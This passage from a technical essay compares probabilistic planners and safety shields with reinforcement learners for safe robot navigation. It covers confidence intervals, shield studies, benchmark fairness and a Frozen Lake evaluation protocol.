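Narrowing the interval to a tenth of its width requires a hundred times as many samples, and a real robot enters a hazard with every slip it records. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the count, helps a little. For the same 1,000 moves, it gives 0.082 to 0.120, which puts the success probability between 0.77 and 0.84.

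These figures assume that A and B share one slip probability. If their probabilities may differ and each is estimated from 500 samples, the engineer needs two 97.5% confidence intervals for both to hold with 95% confidence. The Hoeffding range for the short route then widens to 0.70–0.93. For a model with thousands of transitions, the engineer has to divide the 5% error allowance among thousands of intervals.

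With only two outcomes, the opponent picks the end of the interval where slipping is most likely. With more outcomes, the program starts every probability at its lower limit and assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. Suppose the next cells have values 1, 0.6 and 0, with intervals of 0.6 to 0.9 for the first and 0.05 to 0.2 for each of the others. The lower limits add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to assign. The worst cell gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper limit, and the middle cell gets the other 0.15. The worst-case value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72.

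Planning for the worst case favours familiar routes. Suppose the long route is closed and a new corridor has one risky move, on which the robot has slipped once in 20 tries. At the observed slip rates, the new corridor has a 0.95 chance of success and the short route has 0.81. But the new corridor's slip probability could be as high as 0.35, so its worst case is 0.65. The short route's worst case is 0.73, so a robust planner stays with the short route.

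### Guarantees from simulated runs

A planner that learns from samples also has to find out where each move can lead. Even after a thousand safe moves out of L1, the next one may be unsafe. The planner doesn't have to learn this if the engineer knows the model's graph, meaning which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Otherwise, the engineer usually assumes that every possible transition has probability at least pₘᵢₙ, so the chance of not seeing a given possible outcome in n tries is at most (1 − pₘᵢₙ)ⁿ.

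For pₘᵢₙ = 0.1, 51 trips along the long route are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence over all ten moves, that the route has no hidden exits. For pₘᵢₙ = 0.001, the number of trips is 5,296.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this assumption. It simulates runs, counts where each action leads, and subtracts a Hoeffding margin from every observed frequency, which leaves some probability unassigned. The algorithm treats this remainder as failure when computing the lower bound on success and as success when computing the upper bound. It computes both bounds by interval iteration and uses them to choose where to simulate next.

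In one example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each, but four of five samples end in the dead end. At a 10% error tolerance, the margin of error is 0.48, so the lower bound on the probability of a dead end is 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound on the probability of success is 0.68. With 500 samples, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

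The algorithm can stop at any time and return an interval that is correct with the chosen confidence, though the interval may be too wide to be useful. Ashok and colleagues gave it 30 minutes on each of 16 problems, most of them communication protocols and other distributed systems. Given only pₘᵢₙ, it returned an interval narrower than 0.1 on six problems, but on five the interval still ran from 0 to 1. Given also the number of outcomes each action has, it returned an interval narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16. On a model with 83,153 states, this extra information reduced the width from 1 to 0.0057. The study measured only the width of the intervals, not rewards or violations, and in a simulation a failed run does no damage.

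### A shield for every model in the interval

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the 2025 shield with a risk budget. The agent assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these budgets must now be no more than its current budget even for the worst probabilities in the intervals. The paper proves that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows respects the limit in the real environment, both during and after training.

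The method needs a simulator that can try every action in every state, and either the graph or pₘᵢₙ. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took up to 20,000 samples per action in each state and set the overall confidence to 95%. At the maximum, a grid of 225 cells with five actions would need 22.5 million sampled moves. They trained agents with PPO on two versions each of a video-buffering problem, a 15 by 15 grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. For comparison, they also built shields from the exact probabilities and from the observed frequencies without intervals.

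The robust shields met the safety requirement wherever they could be built. In the slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could guarantee the required safety. Agents using shields based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. As the sample size increased, the rewards earned with the robust shields rose towards those earned with the exact shield.

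These tests are a weak check of the guarantee. Each result comes from 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, and 45 episodes can't reliably distinguish a violation rate of 5% from one of 10%. In four of the six problems, the limit allowed a violation in up to half of all runs. The proof is better evidence than the experiment, but it doesn't cover data collection, when the simulator visits the hazards freely because the shield doesn't exist yet.

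### A shield that learns with the agent

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, deals with a robot that has no such simulator and must collect its data by acting. The paper assumes the graph is known. A Q-learning agent starts behind a shield computed from very wide intervals. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates the intervals from the agent's moves and computes a new shield. The shield allows actions whose risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action meets that limit, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

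A cautious shield can block the moves that would show it to be too cautious. The researchers therefore let the agent's random exploratory moves, 5% of the total, ignore the shield, so the shield gives no firm guarantee during training. When they confined exploration to allowed actions, the agent stopped looking for other routes once it had an acceptable one, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones.

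These are the average results for the final policies over 100 repetitions, with PRISM computing the probability of an unsafe episode:

| Environment | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Ant passing a predator | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Grid with sinkholes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Choice between a safe and a risky road | 5.12 | 0% |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

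On the two roads, an agent without a shield earned a reward of 9.57, but 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. Near the gravity well, it earned 30.35 and was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, even though its reward included a large penalty for violations. With an exact shield, computed from the true probabilities, the agent there earned 19.86 and was unsafe in 4.5% of episodes. The adaptive shield was about as safe, but its agent earned less than half as much. During training, agents with adaptive and exact shields committed about the same number of violations in most environments.

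The aircraft result shows the bias towards familiar routes. The agent found a mediocre route early and sampled it heavily, which narrowed that route's intervals. Better routes it had hardly tried kept wide intervals and looked more dangerous, so the shield held the agent to the mediocre one. More frequent updates didn't generally help. With a new shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the ant's reward fell from 5.27 to −10.74 and its unsafe episodes rose to 9.7%. Each update changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt again.

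The study's default intervals come from an updating rule with no finite-sample guarantee. The researchers also tried intervals with this guarantee, but these need more data and sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find any action below the 5% threshold.

Planners for robots in continuous space need even more data. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate an interval MDP from observed movements without assuming any particular form of noise. They prove that the error shrinks as n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the amount of data and d is the number of state variables. At this rate, halving the error takes 32 times as much data with two variables and 512 times as much with six, whereas halving it by counting outcomes on a grid takes only four times as much.

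### Planning with a model that is too simple

Some robots plan with a model that their designers know to be wrong and rely on checks and replanning to make up for it. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), the route planner assumes that every move goes as commanded. The danger at each place is unknown at first, so the robot measures it where it stands and estimates it nearby with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values at unvisited points and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. Before each move, a separate safety check accounts for all the places where the robot might end up. This check is given the true distribution of the noise.

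The baseline used the same kind of route planner, but its safety check covered only the intended destination. In the first test below, the robot made the intended move with probability 0.35 and otherwise moved diagonally. The second test used continuous noise. In the third, a simulated arm had to push past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any too far.

| Test | Runs | Baseline: success, violations | Full check: success, violations |
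|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80 | 35%, 65% | 100%, 0% |
| Continuous ground | 425 | 41.8%, 49.8% | 70.4%, 6.8% |
| Pushing bottles | 55 | 36.4%, 50.9% | 81.8%, 3.6% |

A crude route planner can therefore do well if the safety check models the noise accurately. On continuous ground, in about 23% of the runs with the full check, the robot committed no violation but was too cautious to reach the goal. When Shinde and colleagues let it relax its safety margin whenever it got stuck, success rose to 88.5% and violations to 9.9%. With the bottles, nobody knew the true noise, so they had to pick a value. A slightly higher value eliminated the violations but lowered the success rate to 76.4%. None of these tests included an RL agent.

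*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a system whose safety check doesn't account for slipping. A small language model proposes a list of moves for a Frozen Lake map, and a program tests the list in a hand-written copy of the map where the robot never slips. If the moves reach the goal without touching a hole, the robot follows them. If the robot slips off the planned path, the language model guides it back one move at a time. A PPO agent, trained on 100 other maps, steers when no plan is ready.

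On a slippery 6 by 6 map, PACT's average reward was 0.93, compared with 0.64 for the PPO agent alone and 0.47 for the language model alone. It replanned 2.85 times per episode. But replanning can only recover from slips that end on safe ice. In a copy of the two-route grid without slips, both routes are safe and the short one is quicker, so this kind of check would approve the short route, which fails 19% of the time on the slippery grid.

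The result is also hard to interpret. PACT's episodes on the slippery map lasted 9.5 moves on average, and the shortest trip between opposite corners takes 10. Even if the 7% of runs that failed ended at once, the successful ones averaged little more than 10 moves, so slipping delayed the robot almost not at all. Such a small delay would be practically impossible on the standard Frozen Lake, where two moves in three slip. The reward and episode length also match those of the PPO agent on the map without slipping to the last printed digit, which may point to a copying error. Either way, the test provides little evidence of how well a deterministic check works on very slippery ground.

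### When the planner pays for its data

If the samples come from a simulator, the planner keeps most of its advantage, because hazards there do no harm and millions of moves are easy to run. An RL agent can also train harmlessly in the same simulator, but the planner gives a stated bound on the risk, which the agent's own learning doesn't provide.

On a real robot, the planner's advantage depends on which routes it can avoid trying. If it measures the short route, it enters a hazard about 100 times in 1,000 samples, roughly as often as a randomly exploring agent does in its first 1,000 trials. But a planner that knows the graph can determine without any samples that the long route never passes a hazard. One that knows only that pₘᵢₙ is 0.1 can establish this with 51 trips along the long route, if it happens to test that route first. Q-learning can't use the graph or pₘᵢₙ, and its convergence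 theorem requires it to keep taking the short route forever.

A planner that must estimate its model can keep its safety advantage, but that advantage comes mainly from knowing the structure of the environment. The best experimental support for this is the adaptive shield, which was given only the graph and learned the probabilities from the agent's own moves, though it sacrificed both reward and the proof. The robust shield kept the proof but took its samples from a simulator. Neither study shows a planner that collects its own data on a real robot, keeps a guarantee throughout, and still reaches the goal as reliably as one that was given the true model.

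## How to design a fair comparison

Georgiev and colleagues gave value iteration the exact slip probabilities but gave Q-learning only samples, so their stochastic tests can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the information. Other setup choices, from the deadline to the number of random seeds, can also bias a result.

### Equal information

An experimenter can deal with the information problem by running separate tracks, in each of which both methods start with the same knowledge:

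| Track | What both methods receive | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model | every transition probability | computing time, and how far the learner falls short of the optimum |
| Simulator | a simulator and a fixed number of moves | how well each method uses its samples |
| Fixed data | one log of past moves | how well each method copes with gaps in the log |

In the model track, the learner can generate unlimited samples, so on a small grid its success rate can at best match the planner's.

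In the simulator track, the verifier and the learner need the same kind of access to the environment. A simulator that can start from any cell makes it easy to sample moves beside a hazard, while a robot must first reach that cell. Both or neither should know the transition graph or the smallest transition probability, pₘᵢₙ, because this knowledge can replace thousands of samples. Among learners, only those that build a model from their samples can use it.

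The fixed-data track corresponds to what *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) calls offline policy learning, which is useful when collecting new data is expensive, slow or unsafe. Suppose the log for the two-route grid holds 1,000 trips, all along the short route. A planner that knows the graph will still choose the long route, while a learner without the graph has no evidence that going north leads anywhere. If the planner then performs better, it is because it was given the graph.

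Two logs of the same size can also differ greatly in value. In *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to imitate a model checker's safety advice in Pac-Man. One network learned from 226,000 examples, collected by letting earlier versions of the network play and adding the states where those versions' predictions were badly wrong. It stayed safe for 300 steps in 58% of games. Another network learned from 226,000 randomly generated examples and stayed safe for 300 steps in 18%. In a fixed-data comparison, both methods should therefore get the same log, and the experimenter should publish how often each action appears in each state.

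### One requirement and one evaluator

Both methods should have the same requirement and deadline. For a reach-avoid task, the learner can receive a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with the trial ending at the goal, in a hazard or at the deadline. Without discounting, its expected reward then equals the success probability that the planner maximizes. Since the best action can depend on the time left, both methods need the number of remaining moves as an input.

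A learner may train better with a discount factor below 1. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends reporting the training and evaluation discount factors separately and using the same evaluation factor for every method. In a navigation test, the evaluation factor should be 1, so that if a learner's training discount factor leads it to take a riskier route, the results show its lower probability of success.

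Software defaults can change the task without anyone noticing. Castro notes that in Atari games where the player has several lives, two widely used RL libraries end the training episode when the player loses one life, while two others continue until the game is over. This difference can greatly affect performance. The equivalent mistake on a grid is to train one method with a limit of 100 moves and the other with no limit.

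After training, the experimenter should freeze both policies, apply them to the true MDP and compute their success and violation probabilities with the same program. A method's own estimate of its success should not replace this test, even when both methods are planners. In ARCH-COMP, a regular "friendly competition" for verification tools, developers run their own tools on shared problems. In one problem from the 2025 round, a patrol robot with random noise in its movements had to reach a target without entering a forbidden area. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists a maximum success probability of 0.81 from the tool AMYTISS and an average lower bound of 0.9998 from IntervalMDP.jl, which used the same spacing of states and actions.

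These numbers can't both be right for the same problem. Abate and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one possible cause is that the problem has no deadline, while they describe AMYTISS as handling time-bounded requirements. Running both controllers through the same evaluator would show whether the controllers differ or only the calculations differ.

For a large model, the evaluator may have to simulate the policy instead of solving its Markov chain. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which simulates the formal model and lets the trained network choose the actions. The MoGym toolbox combines this check with training. Simulation gives only an estimate, but both policies are still tested on the same model.

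The experimenter must also decide in advance whether a learned policy takes its most likely action or samples one. Mazouni and colleagues define an agent as taking the most likely action, but for Gross and Spieker's climbing agent, switching between the two changed the collision probability from 0 to 1. On a small grid, it takes little effort to evaluate both versions and name one as the main result.

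The comparison also needs a definition of convergence. For navigation, a useful measure is the number of samples after which the policy's exact success probability stays within 0.01 of the optimum for the rest of training. It has to stay there because a learner can reach a good policy and then lose it. Checking whether the table of values is correct requires a separate measurement.

### When only trials are available

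An exact evaluator needs a model, so tests on real robots have to rely on trials. Suppose a robot completes 100 trials without a collision. If its true collision probability were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p ≈ 0.03. The result therefore rules out collision rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and it can't rule out 2%. The same calculation gives the number of collision-free trials needed for stricter claims:

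| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a collision |
|---|---|
| Collision rate below 1% | 299 |
| Collision rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Collision rate below 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single collision raises the number for the 0.1% claim from 2,995 to about 4,700.

Comparing two methods takes many trials as well. If their success probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of trials per method is

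n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. Telling 95% from 97% takes about 1,500 trials per method, and telling 90% from 97% takes about 190.

For a 10 by 10 Frozen Lake map, Chakraborty and colleagues computed the exact optimal success probability as 0.827, then simulated the optimal policy between 1 and 100 times and plotted the estimates. They conclude that fewer than 100 runs give a good approximation. That is reasonable for describing one policy, since an estimate from 100 runs will usually fall between 0.75 and 0.90. But distinguishing the optimal policy from a learned policy with a true success probability of 0.80 would take about 3,300 trials of each.

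Their paper also includes a formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, for a guaranteed margin of error. If the result of each run lies between 0 and 1, estimating the average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes at most

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is 18,445.

Rare events are harder still. The ARCH-COMP report includes a model of a sewage plant that developers analysed both by numerical calculation and by plain simulation. The simulations aimed for a margin of 10% of the estimate:

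| Probability of the event | Calculation (s) | Simulation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1.5 in 10,000 | 0.13 | 6 |
| 1.4 in 100,000 | 0.13 | 67 |
| 9.7 in 10 million | 0.11 | 865 |

The calculation is quick partly because the model has only one random variable. The growth in simulation time applies more generally, because rarer events take more runs to observe. In another ARCH-COMP problem, two autonomous cars move into the same lane. For three of the settings, plain simulation estimated the collision probability as exactly 0, while a method designed for rare events gave estimates between 0.5 and 8 in a million. All three would have appeared perfectly safe in a comparison based on plain simulation.

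### Success and violations as a pair

On the standard 4 by 4 Frozen Lake map, a robot that always tries to move up slides back and forth along the top row forever, never falling into a hole or reaching the goal. Its violation probability is 0, the best possible, so violation probability by itself is useless as a score.

Success rate alone doesn't show how a policy fails. Suppose two policies each succeed with probability 0.90, but one ends in a hazard the rest of the time and the other runs out of time. Most operators would much prefer the second. Recording only "failures" would hide this difference, because it counts violations and timeouts together. With a deadline, every trial ends in success, a violation or a timeout, so reporting the success and violation rates also gives the timeout rate.

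Combining success and violation rates into one score hides a value judgement about how much violations matter relative to success. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability 0.95 and violates with probability 0.05, while policy B succeeds with probability 0.85 and never violates. If the score is the success rate minus w times the violation rate, A scores higher when w is below 2, and B scores higher when w is above 2. It's better to set a violation limit beforehand and compare success rates among the policies that meet it, or to state that neither policy is better on both measures.

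*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a collection of simulated robot tasks for safe RL, tested eight learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. It recorded how often each method stayed within a cost limit, and how often it earned the highest reward of all the methods while staying within that limit. The two measures can diverge widely. P3O earned the highest reward within the limit in 8 of the 24 settings but exceeded the limit in 29% of all settings. PPOLag exceeded it in only 4% but came first in just two settings.

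The results table needs a separate column for violations during training. On one CRAX task, in which a humanoid robot must run without exceeding a speed limit, all four constrained methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked through training met the limit at the end, but three had broken it along the way. The study measures these violations as the average amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, divided by the limit. For a robot near a hazard, a simpler count of how many times it enters the hazard is more suitable. That count should include entries during random exploration and during any runs that the planner uses to collect data.

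### Tuning and random seeds

The result of a comparison between learning methods can depend on how well someone chose each method's settings. In CRAX, the PPO-based methods share a setting that limits how much one update can change the policy. On a block-pushing task, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a fourth method, FOCOPS. Omi and colleagues found a similar reversal after training more than 160,000 policies on fixed data. Across 49 datasets, the method IQL overtook another method, BCQ, once the researchers had tuned both.

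Each method should get the same tuning budget, measured in samples or computing time. Planners have settings too, such as the grid spacing in continuous space or the confidence level of the intervals. On a real robot, tuning also causes safety violations. If each of 50 configurations explores the two-route grid at random for 1,000 trials, the robot enters the hazard about 4,750 times before the official training run starts.

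Tuning and testing on the same map favors settings that happen to suit that map, so Castro recommends using separate environments. Reporting the tuning runs as results creates another bias. If 50 configurations are equally good but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best one will look about 9 points better than average. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which describes an automated system for RL research, addresses this by rerunning the best few configurations with random seeds that weren't used to select them.

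A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. Two training runs with different seeds can produce very different policies, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says of reporting a single seed: "It is an anecdote." For n seeds with average score X̄ and standard deviation s, it gives the 95% confidence interval

X̄ ± t · s/√n

where t depends on n. The interval extends 9.0 standard deviations to each side of the average for two seeds, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. In CRAX, the typical margin was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

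Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On two CRAX tasks, the first three seeds happened to give similar results, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20.

Evaluating each policy exactly removes the noise from trials but not the variation between seeds. If an experimenter picks the method with the higher average as better without computing a confidence interval, one of two identical methods will still appear to win. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a false-positive rate above 50% for such comparisons with five runs per task on a set of Atari games. Testing many pairs of methods on many maps produces more false positives. At the usual 5% level, 30 comparisons between equally good methods will produce 1.5 false positives on average, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold.

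The survey also describes the interquartile mean, a popular way to handle outliers that drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This is a bad choice for violations. Suppose 16 of 20 training runs produce a policy that never enters a hazard, and the other four produce one that always does. The interquartile mean of the violation probability is 0, while the ordinary mean is 0.2. For safety, a study should show the result of every training run.

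Even if every training run so far has succeeded, the next one might fail. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds and gives a 95% interval of 0% to 7.1% for an outcome that occurred with none of them. With 10 seeds, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 28%. The scores of the study's deep Q-learning agents also kept fluctuating late in training, so the choice of checkpoint could change a result. The experimenter should fix that choice in advance, for example by always taking the last checkpoint.

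A planner with the true model needs only one run because it gives the same answer every time. If the planner estimates its model from samples, it needs as many seeds as the learner, because different samples can produce different policies.

### Counting the computation

A planner usually solves each map from scratch, whereas a learner may train once on many maps and then handle new ones immediately. Chakraborty and colleagues tested something close to this on 1,000 random Frozen Lake maps, with 100 games on each. Policies that Storm computed separately for each map won 93% of games. A neural network trained to imitate such policies from 760,000 examples won 81%. Although the network was not an RL agent, the trade-off is the same, because it won fewer games but avoided solving a new model for every map.

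Which approach uses less computing time depends on the number of maps. Suppose training takes 10 hours and choosing actions afterwards takes almost no time. If the planner needs 2 seconds per map, training saves time only after 18,000 maps. If it needs 10 minutes per map, training saves time after 60. A study should therefore report separately how long it takes to train, to plan for each map and to choose one action, all measured on the same computer. The training time should include preparing the training data. For the Pac-Man safety network, data generation and training took 9,000 hours of processor time.

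The ARCH-COMP developers ran their tools on different computers, so their run times don't give a reliable ranking. A fair comparison also needs a rule for failed runs. If a planner runs out of time or memory on 10 of 100 maps, leaving those maps out of its average overstates its performance. The experimenter can use a fallback policy on those maps or count them as unsuccessful, but should report how many there were either way.

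### Testing with the wrong slip probability

The main risk of planning with a model is that the model may be wrong, and a test that gives the planner an exact model leaves out this risk. The experimenter should therefore vary the true slip probability while the planner keeps its original assumption.

Suppose one move on the long route of the two-route grid now ends in a hazard with probability 0.25, so that this route succeeds with probability 0.75. A planner that assumes a slip probability of 0.1 on the short route expects 0.81 there and takes it. A robust planner that allows for anything from 0.05 to 0.2 considers the worst case of 0.64 and takes the long route. Their true success probabilities are:

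| True slip probability | Planner assuming 0.1 | Robust planner | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A single test at 0.1 would favour the ordinary planner, and a single test at 0.2 would favour the robust one.

Learning agents need to be tested across the same range of true slip probabilities. An agent trained in a simulator with a slip probability of 0.1 has learned under the planner's assumption, and if it learned well, its results will match the ordinary planner's. An agent trained from scratch at each true value can approach the results in the last column, but it enters hazards while training. Comparing that agent with a planner that never gets new data would not show which adapts better, because only the agent had the chance to adapt. A fair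 test either keeps both fixed or lets both collect the same number of new samples.

The sweep should include at least one structural error. For example, a robot that has just slipped might be more likely to slip again, which a single slip probability cannot describe.

### Shared benchmarks and model files

Versions of a problem with the same name can have different transition probabilities, so a success probability from one version can't serve as a target for another. In Gymnasium's Frozen Lake, a move goes as intended with probability 1/3, while in Chakraborty and colleagues' version the probability on open ice is 10/12.

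Written descriptions can also lead to errors. Abate and colleagues report confusion about which equations were correct in different implementations of an ARCH-COMP building-temperature problem, including whether the system had any control input. The 2025 report added simplified problems, including the patrol robot, so that more tools could take part.

The network verification community compares solvers more strictly, but only on single decisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists every solver's time on the same queries, some of which concern networks for aircraft collision avoidance. On one query, the times ranged from 0.47 to 96 seconds. The queries don't cover a robot's whole route to its goal, so the competition can't replace a navigation benchmark.

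A shared file format can at least ensure that everyone uses the same MDP. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns et al., 2026) presents a format that stores each state, action and transition probability explicitly. PRISM, Storm and the Modest Toolset can all read it, and a Python library lets researchers create such files from their own programs. The format also supports probability intervals, so a robust planner's model can be stored in the same way as the true one. The developers run automatic tests that have already caught many subtle differences in how the tools read and write models.

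The UMB format can't yet store policies or properties, so researchers have to publish the property being checked separately. They can, however, use UMB to store the Markov chain that a policy induces. Anyone with a compatible model checker could then recompute a trained agent's success probability without running its neural network.

### Objections to equal information and small grids

The tracks test the planner both with and without the model. Testing it only without the model would give both methods equal information but remove the main reason people use planners. If the planner succeeds with probability 1 when it has the model and 0.81 when it must rely on samples, the model raises its success probability by 0.19 on that map with that number of samples.

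An engineer choosing between building a model and training without one also needs the unequal comparison. A study can present it, labeled as unequal, if it also reports the effort needed to build the model and the results of the slip sweep. A hand-built model will contain mistakes, and a planner that performs best with perfect probabilities may not perform best with realistic estimates.

The objection to small grids is harder to answer. Chakraborty and colleagues put the practical limit for tools like Storm at about 10⁸ states, while their Pac-Man maze has about 10¹⁶. On any grid that an exact planner can solve, no learner can beat its success rate in the model track, so the planner's win there is uninformative. Small grids are still useful for measuring how far a learner falls short of a known optimum and how many violations it commits along the way.

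An experimenter can find where the ranking changes by adding cells or moving obstacles until the planner exceeds a fixed time and memory limit, then testing the learner on still larger problems. Past that limit, the exact optimum is unavailable and the exact evaluator usually fails soon after, so the experimenter must rely on trials alone. Results from small grids therefore remain weak evidence about the large problems for which engineers most need RL.

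### A protocol for Frozen Lake

The following protocol compares one planner and one learner on the standard 4 by 4 map.

1. Publish the true model, with Gymnasium's standard slips, as a UMB file.
2. State the requirement as `Pmax=? [ !hazard U<=100 goal ]`. Give the learner a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, and let both methods see the cell and the number of moves left.
3. Compute the optimum by value iteration. It will be between 0.74 and 0.75, well below the 14/17 ≈ 0.82 that is possible without a deadline, because roughly one trial in ten is still running after 100 moves.
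4. Set up the three tracks. In the model track, both methods get the file. In the simulator track, each gets 100,000 moves, always starting from the first cell. In the fixed-data track, both get the same log of 100,000 random moves. In the last two tracks, tell both methods which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.
5. Let each method try up to 50 configurations on other 4 by 4 maps, then freeze its settings. Count the samples, computing time and falls into holes.
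6. Run each method with 20 new seeds in every track. The planner in the model track needs only one run.
7. Save the policy every 5,000 moves in the simulator track and at the end of every run. Use the final policy for the main result, with the most likely action in each state, and report the sampled version beside it.
8. Enter each saved policy in the true model and compute its probabilities of success, violation and timeout with one model checker.
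9. In the simulator track, record the number of moves after which the success probability stays within 0.01 of the optimum. Count every fall during training or data collection.
10. Measure the time for training, planning and choosing an action on one computer.
11. Evaluate the final policies again at slip probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6, without retraining. Then give both methods 10,000 moves in each new setting and repeat the evaluation.
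12. Publish the success and violation probabilities for every seed, with a 95% interval for the average difference between the methods. Call one method better only if it has higher success and no more violations, and the interval for success excludes 0.

A tabular learner needs 4 million moves for the simulator track and at most 10 million more for tuning, if each configuration gets one run of 100,000 moves. Georgiev and colleagues' simulator could run about 153,000 moves in under a second, so at that speed all 14 million would take less than two minutes.
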